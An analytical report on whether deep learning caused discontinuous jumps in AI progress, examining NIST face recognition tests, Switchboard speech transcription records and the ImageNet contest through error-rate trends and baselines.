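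Deep networks then broke the record several times in quick succession. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014), from Facebook, reported an error rate of 2.65% with a network trained on 4.4 million photographs of about 4,000 people. Later that year, *Deep Learning Face Representation by Joint Identification-Verification* (Sun, Chen and colleagues) reported 0.85%. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), from Google, reported 0.37% with a training set covering about 8 million people.

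Between the 2012 and 2013 results, the natural log of the error rate fell by 0.48 a year. At that pace, the tenfold fall from 3.7% to 0.37% would have taken about 5 years, but it took about 15 months. The largest single step, from 2.65% to 0.85%, would have taken a little over 2 years. None of these results is a jump, partly because researchers were already improving quickly with older methods. However, the baseline is short and comes from an unusually productive period.

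Labeled Faces in the Wild is better evidence of when the gain happened than of how large it was. Grother and colleagues consider it an easy test because it involves one-to-one comparisons and tolerates a very high false match rate. By 2015 it also left little room for improvement, with an error rate of 0.37%, or about 22 wrong answers in 6,000. Masi, Wu and colleagues wrote in *Deep Face Recognition* that the rapid rise in scores had led to a belief that machines had reached human performance, but that photographs taken in less controlled conditions remained an open problem.

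Programs kept improving after switching to deep networks. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (PNAS, 2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues tested people and four programs on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The people included 57 forensic face examiners, a group Phillips had earlier listed among the standards that programs had yet to reach. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

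| Program | Score | People with a similar median score |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | Students (0.68) |
| 2016 | 0.76 | Fingerprint examiners (0.76) |
| 2017, first program | 0.85 | "Superrecognizers", people with a natural gift for faces (0.83) |
| 2017, second program | 0.96 | Forensic face examiners (0.93) |

All four programs were deep networks. Between 2015 and 2017 they went from the level of untrained students to that of professionals, with intermediate results in between. The test had only 20 pairs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people, which gives 96 comparisons between the two kinds of pair. The two 2017 programs differed by about 11 of these comparisons. The study is good evidence that the programs kept improving, but it is too small to measure precisely how fast.

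NIST's own results from 2018 also show rapid progress late in the period. Developers could submit programs in February and again in June. With false alarms held to 1 search in 1,000, the best miss rate on the 2013 photographs fell from 2.5% to 1.6% between the two rounds. This 36% cut in four months was larger than NEC's from 2010 to 2013. Most developers who entered both rounds halved their errors, and Neurotechnology cut its errors to a fifth. At its earlier pace, Neurotechnology would have needed about 50 years to improve that much. But other companies were already ahead of it, so its leap did not show up in the record.

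The evidence points to several large steps over four or five years, but it does not quite rule out a jump in the record for police searches. If the miss rate had fallen evenly from 4.1% to 0.23%, a test in October 2014 would have shown about 6 years of progress at NEC's rate, or 5 after subtracting the year that passed. A jump would have required the best miss rate to fall by about two-thirds in one year. The error rate on Labeled Faces in the Wild fell by more than that during 2014. Commercial search programs may have improved as abruptly, depending on how quickly companies took up the new methods, but nobody ran the yearly tests that would have shown whether they did.

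## Face recognition since 2018

The gap of almost five years in the police searches was the last long one. NIST has tested verification programs continuously since February 2017, and it reopened its search tests in February 2018. Each developer must wait four months between submissions, but dozens of them submit at different times, and NIST posts results within weeks. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 1* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, March 2020) was the sixteenth edition of the report since June 2017, or about one every two months.

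In 2023 NIST renamed the program the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations*, a separate program now covers image analysis tasks, such as estimating a person's age. The newer record also has breaks. NIST stopped accepting submissions in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and again in 2025, until September 8, to upgrade its computers and add new photographs (Biometric Update, *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*, 2025).

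### How large the steps were

One of the largest steps came between June and October 2018. In June, the best program missed 12.4% of the people it should have found among 12 million, with false alarms limited to 1 search in 1,000. In October, NEC submitted a program that missed 5.8%. The best miss rate had fallen by more than half in four months, a drop of 0.76 in its natural log. Between 2013 and 2018, the log of the best miss rate at the same false alarm limit had fallen by about 0.38 a year, in a smaller database. At that rate, NEC's improvement would have taken two years, so it came about 20 months early. Even at NEC's own slow pace from 2010 to 2013, it would have come only 7 years early.

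Some companies improved more than the record did. NEC's miss rate fell from 20% to 5.8%, and NIST named ten developers that had at least halved their misses on some measure. Microsoft, one of the leaders in June, improved only from 15.8% to 15.6%. Some of NEC's gain may have come from running more slowly, since one of its October programs took much longer to prepare templates than its June program did.

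More than two years later, NEC's October program was still one of the two most accurate at this setting. In early 2021, Grother and colleagues reported that it and a newer program from SenseTime both had miss rates between 3% and 5%. Even if SenseTime's was 3% and NEC's was 5%, the lowest miss rate had fallen by only 40%.

Verification scores improved faster on some photographs than on others. In August 2020 the best programs missed between 0.25% and 0.35% of true matches across visa photographs, at a false match rate of 1 in a million, and police photographs, at 1 in 100,000, according to Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report*. By March 2023 the best miss rate was 0.06% on the visa photographs and 0.21% on the police ones, according to *FRTE 1:1 Verification*, a page where the developer Neurotechnology reproduces NIST's results.

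The error rate on visa photographs fell at most from 0.35% to 0.06%, a drop of 1.76 in log error. At the 2002 to 2010 pace, that drop would have taken a little over three years, and it took about two and a half. Even if a single program had produced all of the improvement, it would not have been a jump.

A graph of one company's results can give a very different impression. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a 2024 set of NIST slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, shows results for successive programs from Rank One Computing, a Denver firm. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, their verification miss rate fell from 28% in 2017 to under 0.2% in 2023. In searches among 1.6 million people, with false alarms limited to 1 in 100, their miss rate fell from 31% in 2018 to under 0.3% in 2023. Much of this improvement was catching up, because NEC's October 2018 program already missed only 0.4% of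 police photographs at the same false alarm limit.

### The slowdown after 2022

Brendan Klare, co-founder and chief scientist of ROC (formerly Rank One), has made the best-known case that progress has slowed. In an April 2025 talk, *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, he argued that error rates fell exponentially from 2017 to 2022 and have fallen only linearly since 2023. An exponential fall removes the same percentage of the remaining errors each year, while a linear fall removes the same number of percentage points.

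Klare used NIST's verification results to compare the ten best programs from the previous three years with the ten best older ones. He found little difference on police photographs. When the programs compared visa portraits with webcam pictures from border crossings, the older group made about 1.5 times as many errors as the newer group. The ratio was about 1.3 on pictures from border kiosks and over 3 on faces turned more than 45 degrees to the side.

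Klare's company sells face recognition, so he has an interest in how buyers read these tests. In the same talk he criticized the default order of NIST's ranking and told agencies they could now give more weight to cost and customer support. But he worked from public NIST data, and the best scores in Neurotechnology's copy also show a slowdown.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best miss rate, March 2023 | Best miss rate, October 2026 | Median developer, October 2026 |
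|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 1 in 100,000 | 0.21% | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Police, 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa and border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| Visa and border, face turned 45° or more | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.31% | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Kiosk | 1 in 100,000 | 3.94% | 3.34% | 13.17% |

On police photographs, the best miss rate fell by somewhere between 7% and 18% a year from August 2020 to March 2023, and then more slowly, by just over 1% a year. The recent decline, from 0.16% to 0.14%, is too small to distinguish a straight line from a slow exponential curve.

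In the table, the best miss rate on strongly turned faces fell by 23% in three and a half years, far less than the threefold gain Klare reports. Klare compared groups of ten programs, and his older group ended in April 2022, so much of the gain must have come either before March 2023 or from programs catching up with the leader.

Some of these comparisons are inexact because the tests may have changed. NIST planned to introduce new photographs during the 2025 closure. Neurotechnology also says the 2026 kiosk test compared only people of the same sex, while the 2023 version had no such restriction. The restriction makes false matches more likely and the test harder, so the kiosk gain may be larger than the table shows.

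An earlier rule change affects comparisons between results from before and after February 2022. If a photograph shows several people, a program may pick a bystander's face and miss a true match. NIST's *Accuracy Consequences of Recognizing Multiple Faces in a Single Image* explains that a program can now submit a template for every face it finds, and NIST counts the highest similarity score among all the combinations of templates. This helps with crowded border photographs but should matter little for visa portraits.

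### Slower progress or an error floor

Scores could be improving more slowly because the programs are, or because better programs could fix few of the remaining errors. On police photographs, the second explanation probably accounts for most of the slowdown. When NIST checked its police searches, it found that unsuitable pictures and wrong labels accounted for a miss rate of about 0.18%. The best miss rate on the verification photographs, which come from the same collection, has settled at 0.20%.

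If 0.18% is also the floor for verification, avoidable misses fell from 0.03% to 0.02% between 2023 and 2026, a cut of a third, compared with 5% for all misses. Rounding alone could produce or hide a change of 0.01 percentage points, so the scores can no longer measure how fast the best programs are improving on these photographs.

The results for older photographs also point to a floor on the miss rate. Faces change over 12 years, which makes pairs taken that far apart harder for the median developer to match. But the best miss rate is no higher on these pairs than on police photographs in general, so most of the leading programs' remaining misses seem to have causes unrelated to age, such as bad labels or unusable pictures. The miss rate of 0.06% on visa photographs in 2023 shows that programs could already get well below 0.2% on good portraits.

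Cleaning the test also changed the scores of programs that had not changed. In March 2020 NIST removed side views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts from its police searches, which lowered every program's miss rate. The rate for NEC's October 2018 program fell from 5.8% to 5% or less, a bigger improvement than removing 0.18% of the searches would give on its own. NIST's count of searches for people absent from the database also fell by 53, to 331,201. A limit of 1 false alarm in 1,000 searches allows only about 331 false alarms, so if the discarded pictures had been causing some, removing them would have let NIST lower the threshold.

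An error floor is a weaker explanation for the kiosk results. The best program still misses 3.34% of true matches in kiosk pictures, and that rate has fallen by only about 5% a year. But some of these pictures may be impossible for any program to match. The camera sits above a touchscreen and often takes the picture while the traveler is looking down, and it can cut off a tall person's face at the eyes, nose or mouth. Nobody has published an estimate of how many kiosk pictures are usable, so slower progress is a plausible but unproven explanation.

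Klare suggested finding out by checking whether the ten best programs fail on the same pairs. If they do, he asked, "are they wrong, or are us humans wrong?" Shared failures could also come from blurred or badly lit pictures that are hard for all the programs, so someone would still have to look at the pictures. He proposed that NIST publish such an analysis and consider giving programs credit for flagging unusable pictures.

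### Stricter settings, ageing and twins

Klare also argued that the verification test has become too lenient. At its false match rate of 1 in 100,000, the ten best programs have nearly the same miss rates on police photographs. They differ much more in NIST's searches, where scores are still improving. Searches among 12 million people need a false match rate of one in several billion, which is tens of thousands of times stricter than the verification test.

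The search results support him. In 2018, after NIST removed the unsuitable pictures, NEC's lowest top-rank miss rate among 12 million people was 0.13%. In February 2023, Idemia's miss rate was 0.12%, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. This was probably also a top-rank score, in which case the miss rate had barely changed in more than four years.

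There was more room to improve when false alarms were limited. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reported a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC at a fixed false alarm rate. If the false alarm rate was 3 in 1,000, as in the NIST results that Klare used, NEC's 2018 program would have had a miss rate between 0.4% and 5.8%. Cleaning the photographs accounts for part of the difference.

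Ageing is one reason the strict settings are harder. NIST built a database from the oldest photographs of 3.1 million adults and searched it with pictures taken up to 18 years later. One of Microsoft's 2018 programs failed to rank the right person first in 0.3% of searches when the pictures were at most two years apart, and in 1.6% when they were 14 to 18 years apart. With false alarms limited to 1 in 1,000, its miss rate rose from 2.7% to 25.9%, mostly because of low similarity scores. The miss rate of NEC's program rose only from 0.7% to 2.7%, so better programs can reduce the problem. Teenagers are especially hard to recognize ten years later because their faces change quickly.

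Twins cause the opposite error. In another NIST experiment, a typical program often raised a false alarm by matching one twin's photograph to the other's, even at the 1-in-1,000 setting. NIST estimated that hundreds of thousands of the 12.3 million people in its police database were twins. Ordinary siblings can be a problem too. When NIST searched 12 million people using a photograph of researcher Mei Ngan's sister, ten programs ranked Ngan first, though with weak scores.

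Twins can therefore limit accuracy at strict settings, just as people listed under two identities can, but they do so even when every label is right. NIST now tests this problem separately, and *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2022) reports on it. Klare doubts that programs will ever tell identical twins apart by their faces and suggests relying on other records about the person.

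A verification test at a false match rate of 1 in 100 million, as Klare proposes, would also need extremely accurate labels. At that rate, ten billion comparisons between different people would allow only about 100 false matches. If 100 of the pairs actually showed one person under two names, an accurate program would use up the whole allowance because the test would count its correct matches as false.

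### Harder photographs

Progress is easier to see where programs still make many mistakes. In 2024 NIST repeated its 2015 test of how well programs find people in video footage. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from the two tests on the same recordings. The lowest miss rate fell from 35% to 5% in a passenger concourse and from 26% to 1% in a public space. In television footage of celebrities, who often face away from the camera, it fell from 62% to 20%.

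These gains are large in percentage points, but they took almost nine years. Misses fell by about 20% a year in the concourse and 12% a year in the television footage, compared with 46% a year in the police searches of 2013 to 2018. The video results can therefore look fast in raw error but slow in log error. Two tests so far apart are too few to show whether the gains came gradually or in a few large steps.

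Programs have also become better at recognizing faces from the side. Klare reported that several could match a side view to the right frontal photograph among 1.6 million people about 95% of the time. The best programs of 2013 did about as well when both photographs were frontal. By 2019, a few programs could already match side views almost as accurately as programs matched frontal photographs in 2010, so the gain since then may be smaller than Klare's phrase "massive progress" suggests.

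Progress on border photographs looks almost stalled in one test, but perhaps not in another. The best verification miss rate for visa and border pictures fell by an eighth between March 2023 and October 2026. But in August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had placed first in NIST's searches with the same kinds of picture, and reported "a significant improvement in performance". This is a vendor's claim, and a company can improve a great deal on its own earlier programs while the best result overall improves much less.

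Because verification has improved slowly, the ten-year cut-off is easy to reach. The best miss rate for visa and border pictures has been falling by 0.037 a year in log error. If a new program cut that rate by 40% within a year, the result would be almost 13 years early and count as a jump, although the miss rate would only fall from 0.14% to 0.08%. A border post that checks 10,000 travelers a day would wrongly reject about 8 of them instead of 14.

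## Speech transcription

Speech transcription is the closest comparison to face recognition because NIST has tested it for even longer. By 2002, NIST had run speech tests for more than 15 years, according to *NIST Rich Transcription 2002 Evaluation* (2002).

The usual score is the word error rate. A tester lines up the program's transcript with a reference transcript made by people and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the missing words (deletions) and the extra words (insertions):

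word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference transcript

If a caller says "I was in the car when she called" and the program writes "was and the car when she called me", it has dropped "I", replaced "in" with "and" and added "me", which is three errors in eight words, or 37.5%. A program that adds many words can score above 100%, so log odds do not strictly apply to this measure, though log error still works.

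### Many tasks, one misleading curve

NIST kept moving to harder kinds of speech. The first tasks had a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar, according to *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016). *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, 1992) described plans for a much larger collection of speech read aloud from the Wall Street Journal. Tests on broadcast news followed from 1996 to 1999, overlapping with tests on telephone conversations. From 2002, NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* series also included meetings. The series last tested telephone speech in October 2004, and its English tests then concentrated on meetings until 2009.

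NIST's graph of this history shows results from tasks of differing difficulty, which are easy to misread as one curve. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reported that the lowest error rate on broadcast news had fallen from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year. In March 2000, the best single program had an error rate of 25.4% on telephone calls, which were harder to transcribe (NIST, 2000). Read as one curve, these results would suggest that the technology became almost twice as bad in about two years. Someone who always followed the newest task could see error rates stay flat for decades while programs improved on every kind of speech.

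Combining results from different tasks can also exaggerate progress. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition* (2026) contrasts error rates of 20% to 30% for the best systems of 2005 with about 4.4% now. But an IBM program had already reached 15.2% on telephone calls in 2004, so the 2005 figures must describe harder speech. Even at a single date, error rates vary widely between tasks. *A Comparison of Online Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and the Nonverbal Responses* (2019) cites error rates of 5.1% on one set of telephone calls, 29.6% on meetings recorded with headset microphones and 40.9% on meetings recorded with one distant microphone, though different groups built the systems.

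### The Switchboard record

Switchboard, the most studied task, consists of telephone calls of about five minutes in which two strangers discuss an assigned topic. The 2000 test also included CallHome, a collection of more casual calls between friends and relatives. Cambridge University's program had an error rate of 25.4% on the two together and 19.3% on Switchboard alone, which implies about 31% on CallHome.

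Researchers reused the recordings from 2000 for more than twenty years. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) collects most of the earlier results, and later papers extend the series.

| Year | Developer | Word error rate | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% | earlier Switchboard calls |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | 2000 test |
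| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | 2004 test |
| 2011 | Microsoft, first deep network | 16.1% | 2000 test |
| 2014 | IBM | 10.4% | 2000 test |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | 2000 test |
| 2016 | IBM | 6.6% | 2000 test |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | 2000 test |
| 2017 | IBM | 5.5%, then 5.1% | 2000 test |
| By 2022 | IBM | 4.3% | 2000 test |

Programs cut their error rate by about 15% a year from 1995 to 2000 (a fall of 0.160 a year in log error), but by only about 5% a year from March 2000 to October 2004 (0.052). Between the first deep network in 2011 and the 5.1% error rate of 2017, they cut it by about 17% a year (0.192). Log error fell nearly four times as fast with deep networks as in the early 2000s, but only slightly faster than in the late 1990s.

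### The first deep network

A speech recognizer of that period had an acoustic model, which matched short slices of audio to speech sounds, and a language model, which favored likely sequences of words. The acoustic model usually represented each sound with a mixture of bell curves. Microsoft researchers replaced these curves with a neural network of seven hidden layers that processed neighboring slices of audio together. This was a year before AlexNet and several years before neural networks transformed NIST's face searches.

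Seide, Li and Yu (2011) reported in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks* that a new method using a deep neural network cut the word error rate on calls from a 2003 test from 27.4% to 18.5%. It and the older program it was compared with learned from the same 309 hours of speech and transcribed the calls in a single pass. This isolates the effect of the network well, but the older program was far from the best available. Another system of the older type, which learned from about 2,000 hours of speech, adapted to each speaker and made several passes, had an error rate of 18.6%.

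The network's contribution in years therefore depends on which older program one compares it with, as well as on the baseline rate.

| Baseline rate | Log error, a year | Gain over the program with equal training data | Gain over the stronger older system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 0.160 | 2.5 years | less than 0.1 years |
| 2000–2004 | 0.052 | 7.5 years | 0.1 years |
| 2000–2011, assuming no progress after 2004 | 0.022 | 18 years | 0.2 years |

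The programs in each comparison existed at the same time, so there are no elapsed years to subtract. The experiment's one-third improvement equals 7.5 years of progress at the pace of the early 2000s. It passes the ten-year cut-off only if one assumes that progress stopped after 2004 and ignores the stronger system.

The improvement over the best earlier result was tiny. On the 2000 recordings, the network's lead over the stronger system was larger, with an error rate of 16.1% against 17.1%, but this was still less than three years of progress even at the slowest baseline rate. The network had matched the stronger system with less than a sixth of the training speech, an important advance that a record of error rates hardly shows.

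Seide and colleagues noted that earlier work with the same type of network had already cut errors by 16%. The advantage of these networks then grew over several years as researchers added training data and combined different networks. Several groups soon reached error rates of 12% to 14% on the recordings from 2000 with systems much simpler than IBM's from 2004, and IBM reached 10.4% in 2014.

The biggest yearly step came next, when IBM's error rate fell from 10.4% to 8.0%. This equaled about six years of progress at the average pace since 2000, or five after subtracting the year it took, but neither it nor any other single result in the series was a jump.

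### How firm the change of pace is

Nearly seven years passed between NIST's last telephone test and the first deep network result, so the pace just before 2011 is uncertain. The 2000 and 2004 tests also used different recordings. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reported that IBM's new system had an error rate of 5.5% on the 2000 Switchboard calls and 7.7% on the 2004 ones. If the 2004 calls were also harder for older programs, the fall from 19.3% to 15.2% understates the progress between the tests. Adjusting for the full difference would increase the yearly fall in log error from 0.052 to about 0.125.

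The 2004 recordings are a useful check on the later gains because researchers had not used them for more than a decade and so had little chance to tune programs to them. IBM's error rate on them fell from 15.2% in 2004 to 7.7% in March 2017. That is an average drop of 0.055 a year in the log of the error rate, barely more than the 0.052 calculated for 2000 to 2004. If programs had kept improving at the earlier rate until 2011, they would have improved hardly any faster afterwards.

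But progress had probably stalled. Saon and colleagues described 2004 as the height of the older technology. The stronger older-style system in the 2011 comparison had an error rate of 17.1% on the recordings where Cambridge had scored 19.3% eleven years earlier. If the record did not improve between 2004 and 2011, the whole gain on the 2004 recordings came in less than six years, a rate of 0.12 a year. That is slower than the 0.192 measured on the 2000 recordings, but still a clear recovery.

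The recordings from 2000 probably make the newer programs look more accurate than they are. Of the 40 people in the Switchboard calls, 36 also appear in the training data, some in as many as eight other conversations, and neural networks are good at memorizing how particular people speak. The evidence therefore supports a change of pace around 2011, from almost no progress to a rate similar to that of the late 1990s, but the size of the change is much less certain than the Switchboard scores alone suggest.

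### The dispute over human parity

In 2015 IBM's researchers extrapolated from past progress and expected programs to match people on Switchboard within a decade. They put the human error rate at about 4%. Microsoft announced parity 17 months later, with an error rate of 5.8%. It could do so this early partly because it had measured a higher human error rate than IBM's estimate.

Xiong and colleagues, who made the announcement, had traced the 4% figure to a "personal communication" cited in a 1997 paper but could not find its original source. To replace it, they added the 2000 recordings to a weekly batch of audio that a commercial firm transcribed for Microsoft. One person transcribed each recording and another corrected the transcript. Neither knew it was a test. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, while the program's was 5.8% and 11.0%. The difference on Switchboard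 is about 21 words in 21,400.

IBM hired its own transcribers and got a different result. Three people transcribed the calls, listening to the audio three or four times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's program was close on Switchboard, at 5.5%, but far behind on CallHome, at 10.3%. Saon and colleagues concluded that nobody had reached human parity, and called parity on CallHome a "distant dream".

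Much of the disagreement on CallHome came from words that the transcribers left out. Microsoft's transcribers omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber did so 20 times. A person who wants a readable transcript may skip such words or a speaker's false starts, but most omissions count as errors under the scoring rules. In earlier work on a different set of calls, transcribers differed by 4.1% to 4.5% when they worked extremely carefully and by 9.6% when they worked quickly. Saon (2017), in *Man vs. Machine in Conversational Speech Recognition*, added that word-for-word transcription is an unnatural task with no world champions to beat, and that people also produce the reference transcripts.

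The dispute matters little for judging the speed of progress, because at the pace of 2011 to 2017, programs took about nine months to go from an error rate of 5.9% to 5.1%, and IBM reported 5.1% before the end of 2017. Microsoft's figure is a fair estimate of routine professional work, and IBM's better represents what careful people can do. On CallHome, IBM's program still had an error rate of 9.9% at the end of 2017, so it was premature to claim parity for telephone conversation in general.

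The reference transcripts contained enough errors to affect the comparison. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin and colleagues, 2022), a linguist corrected them. A script had expanded every contraction, changing "I'm" to "I am" regardless of what the speaker said, and most of the corrections reversed this. The corrected transcripts alone lowered IBM's latest error rate from 4.4% to 2.7%, and changes to the scoring rules lowered it further to 2.3%.

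Under the same corrected scoring, two paid human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. The linguist could consult the human transcripts but not the programs' transcripts, which if anything favored the human services. But IBM's program had the advantage of receiving audio already cut into separate utterances, and its developers had tuned it on the test recordings. A Microsoft commercial service that received uncut audio had an error rate of 4.5%, between the two human services. This is better evidence of parity on Switchboard than the 2016 result, although many of the same speakers may have been in that service's training data too.

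The faulty transcripts also put a floor under the measured error rate, but this explains only part of the slowdown after 2017. The lowest official error rate fell from 5.1% in 2017 to 4.3% in 2022, a cut of 16%. Correcting the transcripts lowered the error rate of IBM's program by 1.7 percentage points. Subtracting that amount from both official rates makes the five-year cut about 24%, whereas programs had previously removed 17% of their errors every year.

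### Speech benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now compare programs on a much wider range of speech. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, scored 86 systems on 12 datasets, using the same rules for cleaning up transcripts. By November 2026 the top systems had an average error rate of about 4.4%, and the best had about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. The average is close to the last Switchboard record, but it comes from different recordings, so it cannot extend that series.

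Difficult recordings still cause many errors. *Towards Operational Conversational Intelligence* (2026) describes a test on audio from body-worn cameras, with background noise and people talking over each other. The program made 84 substitutions, 46 deletions and 27 insertions in 484 words, an error rate of 32.4%. One short sample and one program are weak evidence of what the best current technology can do. But the result does illustrate how systems with impressive benchmark scores can struggle in other uses, a problem that Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues raised in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021).

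The newer benchmarks could also help measure the pace of progress. Srivastav and colleagues published their scoring code and the software that loads the recordings, so researchers can run older programs on the same speech as new ones. These reruns would show how much programs have improved since Switchboard scores stopped being informative, and would avoid the changes of task that interrupted NIST's record.

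## Image classification and the 2012 neural network result

In 2012, a deep neural network won ImageNet, the yearly image-labelling contest, a year after another such network first improved the transcription of telephone calls. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built the winning network, which became known as AlexNet. It mislabelled 16.4% of the test photographs, while the runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, mislabelled 26.2%. People often cite this result as a sudden jump in machine ability.

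### The contest and its results

Each test photograph had one correct label out of 1,000, such as "steel drum" or a particular breed of dog. A program made five guesses for each photograph, and the top-5 error is the share of photographs for which no guess matched the label. The organisers allowed several guesses because many photographs show more than one object. A stricter measure, top-1 error, counts only the first guess. In 2012 the teams had about 1.28 million labelled photographs for training, and the organisers scored the programs on 100,000 others whose labels they kept secret.

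*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists the winners up to 2014. The winning teams published the 2015 figure in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and the 2017 figure in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017). The 2016 figure comes from ImageNet's official results.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Fall, percentage points | Fall, log error |
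|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | – | – |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 |
| 2014 | Google | 6.66% | 5.0 | 0.56 |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 2017 | Momenta and Oxford | 2.25% | 0.7 | 0.28 |

### A baseline of one year

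The contest had run only twice before AlexNet, so the earlier rate of progress can be estimated from only one year's change. The natural log of the winning error fell by 0.089 between 2010 and 2011. At that rate, AlexNet's fall of 0.453 would have taken 5.1 years. It took one, so the result came about four years early. AI Impacts reached the same figure but called the shape of the earlier trend "entirely ambiguous", because a straight line, an exponential curve and many other shapes fit two points equally well.

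Two points also cannot show how much the rate varies from year to year. In the later contests, the yearly fall in log error ranged from 0.18 to 0.62. If the one yearly fall before AlexNet had been 0.62, AlexNet would have counted as slightly late relative to the trend.

The two earlier results also came from different teams. NEC won in 2010 and did not enter in 2011, when the Xerox team moved up from second place. Xerox had cut its own error rate from 33.6% to 25.8%, a much faster improvement than the change between the two winning results. Progress with the older methods then stalled, with the 2012 runner-up doing slightly worse than the 2011 winner. Xerox's improvement and the later stall suggest different baselines for judging the 2012 neural network result.

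| Baseline | Yearly rate, log error | AlexNet's lead, years |
|---|---|---|
| Winners, 2010–2011 | 0.089 | 4.1 |
| Xerox's own entries, 2010–2011 | 0.264 | 0.7 |
| Best older-style programs, 2010–2012 | 0.037 | 12 |

The last row compares AlexNet with the runner-up of the same year, and by that measure AlexNet was a jump. But the comparison is valid only if the contest was equally hard each year, and the organisers kept changing the labels. They replaced 321 of the 1,000 in 2011, partly to remove scenes such as "New Zealand beach", and another 90 in 2012 with dog breeds. Russakovsky and colleagues consider the results comparable because the contest stayed the same size. However, Xerox's error rate rose from 25.8% to 27.1% in 2012, which suggests that the dog breeds may have made the task harder and hidden some of the older methods' progress.

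The result is sensitive to small changes in the task's difficulty. If the new labels in 2011 made the task just 1.3 percentage points easier, the true improvement that year was small enough that AlexNet would pass the ten-year cut-off even on the ordinary baseline.

Comparing results on the same set of photographs avoids this problem. Krizhevsky's team also ran a version of its network on the 2010 test photographs, whose labels were public by then. Its top-5 error was 17.0%, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner and 25.7% for the best result published in 2011. By this measure, the network came about 3.5 years early. This supports the estimate of about four years, though the 3.5-year figure still relies on a single earlier improvement, from 28.2% to 25.7%.

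None of this is due to luck in the choice of test photographs. Using 100,000 photographs, Russakovsky and colleagues put AlexNet's error rate between 16.0% and 16.8% with 99.9% confidence. The uncertainty is all about what to compare that rate with.

### The first of several large steps

In percentage points, AlexNet's improvement was almost twice as large as any other. In log error, the improvements in 2014 and 2015 were both larger, and the average yearly fall over the three years after AlexNet was 0.51, slightly more than AlexNet's 0.45. The yearly improvements rank in the same order when measured in log odds. None of the results after AlexNet came even one year earlier than the average rate since 2010 would predict.

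The record therefore shows that progress sped up from 2012 onward. AlexNet was the first large step, and it looks exceptional mainly because scores had improved so little the year before. If the contest had begun in 2012, no single year would have stood out as a jump.

The reaction to AlexNet probably helped keep up the pace. The contest attracted 24 teams in 2013, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). The companies that made face search programs adopted the same kind of network within a few years.

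Programs also passed human scores during this period, although the human scores come from only two people. One practised on 500 photographs and then had a top-5 error rate of 5.1% on a sample of 1,500, compared with 6.8% for Google's 2014 winner on the same sample. The other practised on 100 and had an error rate of 12.0%, often failing to think of the right label. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) estimates that programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and three more to match a trained one.

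### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

Someone extending the trend in winning scores would have expected an error rate of about 23.5% in 2012, but other evidence was also available.

By 2012 convolutional networks were more than twenty years old, and banks had used them in the 1990s to read handwritten cheques. In 2011 a team led by Dan Cireşan at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute, won a contest to identify German traffic signs. Its networks had an error rate of 0.54%, about half the rate measured for people. The team also won a contest on handwritten Chinese characters that year. It trained its networks on graphics processors, chips designed for video games that perform many similar calculations at once. The Toronto team also used graphics processors, as an Amsterdam team had done for ImageNet in 2011 to train an older kind of program.

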